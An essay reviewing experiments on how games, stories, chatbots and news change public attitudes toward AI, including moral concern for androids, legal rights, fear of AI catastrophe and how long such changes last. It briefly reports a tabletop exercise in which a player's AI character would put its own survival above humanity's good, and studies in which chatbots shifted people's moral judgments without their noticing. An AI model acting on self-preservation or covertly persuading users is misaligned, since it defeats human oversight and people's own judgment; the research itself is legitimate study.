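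In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried a legal argument instead. They asked 1,270 Americans about 11 possible rights for future robots and AI programs, including rights to own assets, to receive pay and to stay switched on. On average, participants initially opposed every right except protection from cruel treatment, which they favored. They then spent an average of 98 seconds reading one of four sets of cards and answered questions about the same rights again.

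| What the cards explained | Participants | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Some nonhuman entities, such as companies and a river in New Zealand, have legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| The law doesn't reserve legal personhood for humans | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

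Opposition softened, but on average participants still disagreed with every right they had opposed before. Support for letting AIs sue and be sued, for example, rose from −0.83 to −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. About 17% of the participants who had been opposed overall were in favor afterwards.

No group answered the questions without reading cards, so part of each rise could come from answering them twice. Comparing the groups is more informative because the researchers assigned the cards at random. Support rose by 0.41 points among people who read about companies and rivers, and by 0.13 among those who read about women, slaves and children. The content of the cards therefore seems to matter, although the cards about companies and rivers may also have made the researchers' purpose more obvious.

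The cards about the history of human oppression had the weakest effect, which raises doubts about *Detroit*, whose story relies heavily on a parallel with that history. But the cards described it in general terms and never mentioned machines, whereas the game shows players androids suffering the same injustice.

Support for legal rights can also rise without a change in moral consideration. People accept that a company can own property and go to court without thinking that it can suffer. Even support for a ban on cruelty is ambiguous. Lima and colleagues included this right because of an argument that people who are cruel to robots may become cruel to each other. Someone who accepts that argument may want to protect robots only for the sake of humans.

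### Four exchanges with a chatbot

The most direct evidence on moral consideration comes from an online experiment with 397 American participants. They first rated chimpanzees and digital humans, which are detailed computer simulations of people. Each participant then had a four-round conversation with the language model GPT-4o. The model argued to half of them that harming a chimpanzee is as bad as harming a typical human, and made the same argument about digital humans to the other half. The table shows how the second group rated digital humans, where 100 means equal to a typical human.

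| Rating of digital humans | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| How bad it would be to harm one | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 |

The published effect on the harm rating is *d* = 0.59, which seems to come from dividing the rise by the spread of people's changes. Dividing it by the spread of the ratings themselves, as in most of the other experiments, gives about 0.35. Both groups talked to the same model, so a pleasant conversation with an AI can't by itself explain the result.

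As the researchers acknowledge, though, participants' desire to please them probably explains some or much of it. After the chat, participants saw their original answers next to an instruction to change them if their views had changed.

#### Doubts about sentience

The researchers told participants that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants still rated that capacity at only 54 out of 100, so many evidently didn't accept the premise of the thought experiment.

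These doubts were closely linked to moral concern. Across both kinds of being, each extra point of perceived capacity to suffer was associated with a harm rating 0.65 points higher, compared with 0.12 for intelligence. According to an analysis by GPT-4o, most of what participants wrote in the chats was about the capacity to suffer.

The researchers estimated how much of the chat's effect came from reduced doubts about suffering, but they seem to have swapped two figures. They attribute 5.9 points of the rise in the harm rating for chimpanzees and 0.6 points of the rise for digital humans to reduced doubts, but the chimpanzee rating rose by only 3.7 points in total. If the figures were swapped, reduced doubts account for nearly half of the 12.5-point rise for digital humans. That would fit the size of the change in perceived suffering, although this part of the analysis is correlational.

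There seem to be two ways to raise concern for machines. A video of someone attacking a robot makes people feel sorry for it whether or not they believe it has feelings. An argument can persuade them that a machine could suffer, and their moral judgment then changes too. *Detroit* relies mostly on sympathy, but a sound argument is more likely to affect people's views of machines outside the story.

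#### Interactive media without a plot

A chatbot's user can type any objection and get an answer to it, while a player of *Detroit* can only pick from options that the writers prepared. If the player thinks that Kara is only imitating fear, the game can't respond. But the chat has no character to protect and no consequences for a bad decision, so any effect it has doesn't depend on guilt, identification or suspense.

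However, responding to objections may not be what makes the chat persuasive, since no group read the same arguments without being able to reply. Researchers could test this with the yoked design by showing each reader a transcript of someone else's conversation. If readers changed their minds as much as the people who chatted, the arguments alone would be responsible.

A more recent experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), suggests that chats can change moral judgments about other subjects. In it, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. The chatbot tried to shift their judgment in only four of the conversations. Judgments changed only after those four, and the change was still there two weeks later. Participants didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so a wish to please the researchers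 is a less likely explanation than in the experiment on digital humans.

The chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient, so a chatbot given the opposite instructions might lower concern for digital humans just as easily.

### Comparing these results with games

The table sorts the experimental results by the attitude they concern.

| Attitude | What changed it | What made little or no clear difference |
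|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and willingness to use | Telenoid story | Feature film |
| Comfort and liking | Telenoid story, lectures on robot minds | Videos of a harmed robot, which had mixed effects |
| Mind perception | Lectures on robot minds, chat about digital humans | Clips of attacks on Spot and Atlas |
| Moral consideration | Chat about digital humans, clip of an attack on Atlas (both up), text about radioactive mines (down) | Instructions to take an emulation's perspective |
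| Support for legal rights | Cards about nonhuman rights holders | Cards about human history, which had a small effect |

The two experiments that used a fictional plot, one with the Telenoid story and one with the feature film, measured usefulness, eeriness and willingness to use a robot. The results on moral consideration come from clips, short descriptions and a chat. None of these experiments shows whether an ordinary story about a robot, in which the audience makes no choices, makes people think it is wrong to harm robots.

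No study, then, allows a comparison of a game with passive fiction on the same moral measure. The closest match is on social acceptance. After playing as Kara for half an hour, Boch's students in Ireland were more willing to let an android look after their children, while viewers of *Robot and Frank* were hardly more willing than the control group to use a care robot. These results don't show that playing works better, because the students' answers were compared with their own earlier ones, while the viewers were compared with another group. Caring for a child is also a different job from helping an old man.

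For a fair comparison, researchers could give De Freitas and colleagues' four statements about harming and exploiting robots to four groups: people who had played as Kara, watched a recording of the same chapters, chatted with a language model or played an unrelated game. If playing as Kara had an effect of 0.35, about the size of the rise after the chat, detecting it would take about 130 people per group. The two experiments with Kara had at most 25 per group.

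## Fear of AI as a separate attitude

De Freitas and colleagues' statements cover how people may treat robots, but not what robots might do to people. The fourth premise of the claim about *Detroit* is that games also change fear of AI.

Some people combine sympathy with fear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Safety researchers agreed most strongly that some present or future AIs may be moral patients, averaging 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. They also disagreed most strongly with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. There were probably only seven safety researchers, since all their averages are multiples of one-seventh. But the combination makes sense, because someone who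 expects future AIs to have goals and feelings has reason to both care about and fear them.

Worry about AI also comes in several kinds. People may feel uneasy near a robot, fear losing income if AI takes their jobs, or believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The last is a prediction, and someone can hold it while feeling relaxed around robots.

These worries don't always move together. Küster and colleagues' robot clips increased both discomfort with robots and hope about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that ratings of existential risks and of immediate ones, such as bias and job losses, formed separate factors. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people,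 and existential risk the least. A single question about whether technology threatens mankind, like the one that showed no change in the Irish experiment, could miss a rise in one worry and a fall in another.

### An AI that feels and an AI that acts for itself

Stories about AI usually combine sentience, the capacity to feel, with autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 participants. In three earlier pilot studies, 374 people defined the terms, ranked the capacities they involve and tried out the descriptions for the experiments.

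Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the first experiment, half of them read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and had once stopped its calculations to read about wind. The other half read that it could do none of this. The second experiment varied whether Corion had feelings, such as intense pleasure at a cool breeze. The third and fourth varied both traits, so Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In the first two experiments, everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

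The main questions were about robots and AIs in general. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for the last two experiments were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Effect | First (254 people) | Second (256) | Third (741) | Fourth (1,451) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on moral consideration | 0.44 | not tested | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Sentience on moral consideration | not tested | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
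| Autonomy on perceived harm | 0.28 | not tested | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentience on perceived harm | not tested | 0.32 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Sentience on support for bans | not tested | 0.30 | −0.15 | no clear effect |

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy raised perceived threat more. This is right overall, but the first two experiments suggest the opposite for both outcomes, and in the fourth, sentience raised moral consideration only slightly more than autonomy did. Autonomy also raised moral consideration in all three experiments that tested it, so people who read about a self-directed AI became both more concerned for AIs and more afraid of them.

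A plausible explanation for the mixed results on sentience and harm is that people feared the autonomy they inferred from sentience. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion had feelings also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. In the later experiments, participants were told whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer had a clear effect on fear. But ChatGPT came out between the second and third experiments, which could also have changed how people reacted.

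In the third experiment, people who read that Corion was both sentient and autonomous saw AI as more harmful than those who read that it was only sentient (*p* = 0.049), but didn't give AIs clearly more moral consideration. A game in which a suffering android also acts for itself may therefore make players more afraid of AI than a game in which it only suffers, without making them more sympathetic.

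| Game | Moral consideration for AIs | Fear of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| An android suffers and can't act for itself | Rises | Little change |
| An android suffers and rebels | Rises about as much | Rises |
| An AI pursues a goal and feels nothing | Rises a little if the AI is harmless | Rises |

Kara belongs in the second row once she breaks her programming. The first row probably requires a game that makes it obvious the android isn't independent. Otherwise, players may assume that a machine with feelings also has a will of its own, as people did with Corion. Corion doesn't fit the third row because Corion never hurts anyone. In Ladak and colleagues' conjoint study, people were more reluctant to harm AIs that cooperated with humans, so a game about an AI that destroys humanity would probably raise fear and lower sympathy.

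The predictions are rough, because reading a page of facts is unlike playing a game for hours. The scale of perceived harm also mixes the different worries. For example, its item that robots and AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people" could refer to unemployment or to extinction. Detecting effects of 0.11 to 0.28 on fear would take roughly 200 to 1,300 people per group, so the lack of change among 35 Irish students is very weak evidence that *Detroit* does not affect fear.

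### Headlines, arguments and a talk

The best evidence on whether media change belief in catastrophic risk comes from Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments with 10,800 people, which found that a few headlines can change this belief slightly. Some participants saw five news items about existential threats from AI, others saw items about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential items raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

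Arguments had an even smaller effect in an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, read one of 11 arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. With about 500 people, a gap that large between increases and decreases would arise by chance around 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

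One of the 11 arguments was a control that AI Impacts introduced as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. This suggests that many of them were responding to the introduction, or guessing what the researchers wanted, instead of assessing the reasons. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

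Field randomly assigned the AI experts one of four readings. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen as a vivid scenario of the near future, and another was a *Wired* article that avoided the topic of existential risk. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, and the shifts were too small to establish an effect. With about 28 people per reading, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.76 standard deviations or larger.

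A live event seemed to have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Their average estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had known only a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The researchers also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people shaken by the talk may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand.

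Measuring beliefs twice is still better than asking people whether they changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic AI risks after about three minutes with educational material. In AI Impacts' poll, only 20% of respondents gave a higher number after reading an argument. The materials and questions were different, but a gap this large is a reason to distrust players' reports that a game changed how they see AI.

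#### When a risk feels close

No experiment on AI risk used a story that participants could shape, but *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with other dangers. It reports one study on cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and another on a cyberattack on satellites (894). In each, one group worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives after the event, a second read an expert's story on the same issue, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

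Writers felt that the risk was closer to their own lives than readers did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their support for relevant policies was also higher than readers', but this gap varied much more by topic, from 0.16 standard deviations for science funding to 0.54 for satellites. Support in the science-funding group was not significantly higher than among people who wrote about something unrelated.

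A game could similarly make an AI takeover feel close without changing what players want governments to do about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of interactivity, because the experts' stories had different plots and weren't about the participants' own lives.

### Games about AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether any game changes belief in AI catastrophe. Three games or exercises would be obvious candidates for such a test.

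In the browser game *Universal Paperclips*, the player tries to make as many paperclips as possible. According to Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, upgrades automate production until the game is "basically playing itself". The game is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making AI, which illustrates how a machine could destroy humanity without hating it. The game would be a good test of the third row of predictions because its AI has a goal but no apparent feelings.

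In the role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising*, teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and decide which AI research to pursue, and a facilitator determines what happens. Sessions take four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). One of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk.

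*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons from 43 games, drawn by three facilitators who helped create the exercise and co-wrote the paper. In at least 25 of the games, most players already worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many of them may have been worried about AI before playing, and even a before-and-after survey of such players would reveal little about the public.

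In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recounts playing the AI in a tabletop exercise offered by the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* forecast. A dice roll decided that his character wasn't evil but would put its own survival above humanity's good if it had to choose. He felt this gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose values conflict with what people want. This is one participant's impression, and he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended.

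| Game or exercise | Control group | Beliefs measured before and after | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Paperclips* | None | No | Journalists' impressions |
| *Intelligence Rising* | None | Unclear: Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention evaluations of participants, but no results seem to be out | Facilitators' reflections |
| *AI 2027* exercise | None | No published measure | Participants' impressions |

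Researchers have run somewhat better tests of whether interactive media teach people about biased AI. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) measured 30 players' understanding before and after a party game, apparently without a control group. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static material and a basic control group. The interactive and static groups both improved, and whether interactivity helped depended on the topic. Both studies measured knowledge of how AI behaves, and someone can learn that image generators are biased without becoming more afraid of AI.

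### Has a frightened player learned something?

Suppose someone plays *Universal Paperclips* and raises their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 0% to 5%.

The game arguably informed this player, because people can underestimate a danger when they have never imagined how it could happen. Someone who assumed that only a malicious machine would harm people learns that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could do so too. The player's answer also ends up closer to the median of 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite. The new worry needn't replace others. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms, although the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called such narratives "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss today's risks instead.

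One reason to think the game misled the player is that its disaster happens because a designer wrote it. A vivid chain of events can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario needs six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 26% chance (0.8⁶). An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that stories of superintelligence don't necessarily show "where the greatest risk lies" just because they are easy to talk about. Some people also raise their estimates without a good reason, as the argument about music suggests. Kestin and Soares's audience started with estimates far above the AI researchers' average of 16.2% and then raised them further. However, the audience was asked about a future in which nobody restrains AI companies, and the researchers could be wrong.

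*Universal Paperclips* can give a player a good reason to stop thinking that an AI catastrophe is impossible, because it illustrates a mechanism they hadn't considered. But it can't justify putting the probability at 5% rather than 1% or 20%, because it offers no evidence on whether engineers would build such a machine or fail to stop it. The *AI 2027* exercise can't justify a specific probability either, because its organizers set the pace of AI progress and dice rolls determine the AI's values.

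Researchers could test which kind of change occurs by making two versions of a game with the same AI, goal and explanations. The AI would escape human control at the end of one version, and engineers would shut it down in time in the other. A control group would play an unrelated game. If both versions raised players' estimates of the risk from AI equally, players would probably be responding to the game's explanation of how an AI could become dangerous. If only those who saw the AI escape became more worried, they would be treating the writers' choice of ending as evidence about the real world.

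## How long the changes last

The final premise of the claim about *Detroit* is that changes in attitude outlast the session. Someone who finishes *Universal Paperclips* worried about AI, for example, may have stopped worrying a month later. Boch's two experiments with Kara measured attitudes only around the time of play, so the evidence on whether changes last comes from other games, stories and conversations.

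### What a delayed test has to show

A change has lasted if players still differ from the comparison group days, weeks or months later. Many participants never answer the delayed questions, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people play *Detroit* and it changes nobody's attitudes. Half of them rate their concern for androids at 5 out of 7 and half at 3, so they average 4, the same as the comparison group. If 40 of the more concerned half answer the later survey but only 20 of the less concerned half do, the players' average will be 4.33. Unless the comparison group loses people in the same way, the game will seem to have had a lasting effect. Simonovits and colleagues checked for this distortion in the Roma experiment.

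The gap between the groups can shrink, stay the same or grow. One way it can grow is through what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which people discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source but remember the message, so its influence increases. This seems more likely with incidental facts in a story than with Kara's fear in *Detroit*. A player who finished the game thinking her fear was sad but made up would have to remember the fear months later and forget that it was made up, and few people will remember Kara but forget that she comes from a game.

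An effect can also grow because players keep thinking about the story. To distinguish this from a sleeper effect, researchers could remind a random half of the players right after the game that writers invented the androids' feelings. If the reminder lowered concern at first but those players later caught up with the rest, that would be a sleeper effect. If concern rose equally in both halves, continued thinking would be the better explanation.

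### Stories compared with plain messages

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 experiments in which some people got a story and others got a plain message, such as a brochure. Researchers tested people right afterward and again one to 180 days later, with an average delay of 62 days. All but two experiments were about health.

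The table shows how much more persuasive the stories were, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. It draws on 51 results from immediate tests and 66 from delayed ones.

| Outcome | Right after | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behavior | not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |
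| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |

Oschatz and Marker conclude that stories keep their advantage over plain messages for up to six months. That advantage can last even if the stories' own effect fades. Suppose a story changes attitudes by 0.40 at first and a brochure changes them by 0.23, a gap of 0.17. If the story's effect later falls to 0.19 and the brochure's falls to zero, the gap grows slightly even though the story has lost more than half its effect. The results do suggest that some of the stories' effect lasts, because unless the plain messages ended up pushing people the wrong way, the stories still had an average effect on attitudes of about 0.19 or more at the delayed test.

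Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage of stories was smaller by 0.002 standard deviations for each additional day of delay (*p* = 0.037), which suggests that it fades. They treat this as close to zero, but it adds up to 0.12 over two months. If the advantage is 0.16 at the average delay of 62 days, then at that rate it would be about 0.28 after one day and gone after about 140 days. This is a comparison between studies, so the delay may not be the cause. Laboratory experiments had a larger delayed advantage than field experiments (0.36 against 0.11), and if they also had shorter delays, that alone could produce the slope.

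*Detroit* is fiction, and the seven experiments with fictional stories found a delayed advantage of only 0.08, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

In theory, the effects could either fade or grow. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments. Absorbed audiences may not do this, so the absorption that keeps players from arguing with *Detroit* could also make its effect short-lived. But a moving story can stay on someone's mind for days. One of the 14 experiments was published in 2007 as Appel and Richter's *Persuasive effects of fictional narratives increase over time*. Overall, Oschatz and Marker found no significant difference between the immediate and delayed results, so they have no evidence that stories usually become more persuasive over time relative to plain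 messages, which the sleeper effect might lead one to expect.

### Games with a delayed test

Few experiments on games include a delayed test. The Hungarian experiment did, but its estimate of the effect on prejudice against Roma people after a month was too imprecise to show whether the effect had lasted.

A clearer result comes from *Can video games change attitudes towards history?* (2021), in which Kolek, Šisler and colleagues tested 148 young adults. The experimental group played a version of *Czechoslovakia 38-89: Borderlands*, which uses several people's perspectives to teach players about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans, Czechoslovakia's German-speaking minority, after the Second World War. The control group played a similar game with an unrelated story, according to Kolek's dissertation, *Empirical research on the representation of historical information* (2020).

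Participants rated the expulsion overall and gave opinions on specific aspects of it. The table shows how much more negative the game made players' views compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Attitude toward the expulsion | Right after play | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.34 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Specific aspects | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Over 80% of the initial change in the specific opinions lasted. Opinions about whether the expulsion was fair seem to have changed most, so the experiment is more relevant to moral attitudes than one about factual knowledge would be.

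The results don't establish that general attitudes fade while specific ones last. If that were the pattern, *Detroit* players might still think it's unfair to make a feeling android stand at the back of the bus, while their view of androids in general drifted back. But even if all 148 people returned, in two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval for the delayed general effect would run from about −0.16 to 0.48, so the general change could have disappeared or lasted in full.

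Kolek, Martinková and colleagues (2024), in *Is video games' effect on attitudes universal?*, used the same game with 137 other young adults and again found an immediate change at both levels. They conclude that such games have stable short-term effects. The evidence for a lasting change still comes from the earlier experiment alone, and neither experiment found a change in implicit attitudes.

Kolek, Šosvald and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Positive Attitudes Through Narrative-Driven Digital Heritage Games*, mention another study with a delayed test, this one of two climate games. Players' attitudes changed right after both games, but the change lasted for only one. The study had no control group, so the lasting change could have come from something else players saw or read about the climate in the meantime.

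The 2025 paper's own experiment, with 116 pupils in Sarajevo, tested attitudes only right after 23 minutes of a game about children in war. Players' feelings toward refugees became warmer by 0.39 standard deviations compared with a control group. The researchers found no significant change in whether players thought refugees threaten or enrich a country, or in whether they would accept refugees as friends and neighbors. If games mainly change feelings, a delayed test is especially important, because a feeling may pass once the player stops thinking about the characters.

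#### Lessons about bias after eight weeks

A game can also teach a skill, and *Testing the Power of Game Lessons* (Martey, Shaw and colleagues, 2014) tested how long such a skill lasts. The researchers randomly assigned 480 students to play one of four versions of a puzzle game or watch a training video. The game and the video both taught people to avoid three biases: the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behavior by their personality and neglecting their situation), confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes), and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others).

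Eight weeks later, 184 of the students answered the questions again online. The table gives average bias scores on a scale from −100 to 100, where higher positive scores mean more bias. The figures for the game combine its four versions. The last column covers only the students who answered again.

| Bias | Training | Before | Right after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | Game | 24.4 | −15.2 | 2.2 |
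| | Video | 24.0 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Confirmation bias | Game | 23.6 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| | Video | 21.7 | 22.8 | 16.7 |
| Bias blind spot | Game | 14.2 | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| | Video | 10.3 | 11.8 | 5.2 |

On the fundamental attribution error, the game's lead over the video shrank from about 25 points to 15 but remained significant. On confirmation bias, the lead was no longer significant after eight weeks because the video group improved, while the game group's score hardly changed. The viewers who returned had started with a score of 23.1, slightly worse than the average viewer's, so lower initial bias doesn't explain their improvement.

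Two of the four versions had a fuller plot, in which the player infiltrates a training center, discovers that its owner makes robots out of human brains, and makes a final choice that determines the ending. The fuller plot made no significant difference to any of the biases, immediately or after eight weeks. This is weak evidence about *Detroit*, because the plot had almost nothing to do with the lesson.

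The experiment also doesn't show that moral attitudes last. The students learned a procedure they could practice every day, such as considering someone's circumstances before judging their character. Concern for androids is an attitude rather than a procedure, and it has no agreed right answer to learn.

With so many dropouts, researchers also need a large starting sample to detect a lasting effect. If a game's effect of 0.24 halved within eight weeks, detecting the remaining 0.12 would take about 1,100 people per group by the 16/*d*² rule. If only 38% of people returned, as in this experiment, researchers would have to start with about 2,900 per group.

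### Two weeks after talking with an AI

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports more encouraging results for moral judgments. Of the 53 people who discussed immoral acts with a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, 47 returned after 14 to 16 days. The six who didn't return had initial ratings similar to those of the people who did.

The table shows returning participants' average ratings of how immoral the acts were, on a nine-point scale. Only 26 of these participants had given ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for stricter ones.

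| Chatbot's aim | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgments | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgments | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* provides evidence that the shifts lasted two weeks, but not that they grew. Teng, Zhong and colleagues report that the effects strengthened over that time. The shifts were larger at the second test, but the ratings right after the chats and two weeks later didn't differ significantly. Ratings in the lenient condition fell by another 0.17 points over those two weeks, but so did ratings of the acts people had discussed with the neutral chatbot.

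The design may also exaggerate the shifts. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people answer again, because some of them were extreme by chance. This regression to the mean would push ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for, even if it persuaded nobody. The neutral chats wouldn't reveal the problem, because their average rating started near the middle. The researchers say that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

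The chats had less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Overall, punishment ratings shifted slightly right after the chats, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. A lasting change in what people think is wrong may leave their opinions about what should be done about it largely unchanged. Similarly, a game might lastingly convince a player that it is wrong to hurt a conscious android without changing their opinion about laws to protect it.

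This experiment bears on machines only by analogy. Participants judged things people do to each other, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. An AI chatbot did the persuading, but participants did not judge how it should be treated. The chatbot also argued about the same cases that participants later rated again, whereas *Detroit* would have to change players' opinions about machines that don't appear in the game.

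### What could preserve or erode concern for machines

Four influences could make attitudes toward artificial beings last longer or fade sooner than attitudes toward people or historical events. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on players of a game about androids, so the arguments here are mostly guesses.

Players have few chances to act on what they feel about androids. A woman who reads a moving story about cancer can book a screening, and doing so may strengthen her view that screening matters. Four of the experiments in Oschatz and Marker's review measured such behavior after a delay and found that stories still had an advantage. A player who finishes *Detroit* wanting androids to be free has no android to free. The attitude may fade because nothing reminds the player of it. But the player also never has to give anything up for it, and people can hold on to a principle for years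 under those conditions. Fading seems more likely, because a new opinion that someone never uses is easy to forget.

Many players also use AI tools every day, and unlike Kara, these tools don't run away from a violent owner or protect a child. Whether using them erodes the game's effect should depend on which attitude changed. A player who came to believe that today's chatbots suffer may drop the belief after using chatbots that show no sign of it. But using an unfeeling chatbot is no reason to stop believing that a machine would matter if it could suffer. Attitudes about conscious machines should therefore last longer than attitudes about current ones.

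The only evidence on how long the changes last is indirect. In the AIMS team's comparison of two samples, the Prolific group had more experience with AI and less moral concern for AIs, but experience explained very little of that gap. Using AI could also sustain concern, since many chatbots are cooperative and express emotions, two of the features that made people most reluctant to harm an AI in Ladak and colleagues' experiment.

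Repeat play is the influence most specific to games. Few people finish *Detroit* in one sitting, so even a single playthrough brings them back to Kara over days or weeks, and a second one can revive changes in attitude that have faded. Oschatz and Marker included only experiments with a single exposure, so their estimates may be too low for a long game. The meta-analysis by Kolek and colleagues linked longer play to larger changes, but that link doesn't show whether returning to a game later makes the changes last. Replaying could also weaken the effect if players notice how the writers steer them or start hunting for trophies. To find out, researchers could ask a random half of the players to return to the game a month later, then test everyone a month after that.

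News about AI is constant and reaches players and nonplayers alike. By contrast, the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans is rarely in the news, so the Czech players probably learned little about it between the two tests. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that a few headlines can slightly change beliefs about AI risk, but they did not show whether news preserves or erases a game's effect. A report about Anthropic's ban on abusing its models might remind a player of Kara, while Suleyman's reply might persuade the same player that machine feelings exist only in fiction.

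News can also narrow the gap by changing the comparison group's attitudes. Suppose players of *Detroit* rate their concern for conscious androids at 4.3 out of 7, against 4.0 in the comparison group. A year of stories about machine consciousness then raises the players to 4.5 and the comparison group to 4.4. The players' concern has risen, but the game's effect has shrunk by two-thirds, from 0.3 points to 0.1. The comparison group has learned from the news most of what the players learned from Kara.
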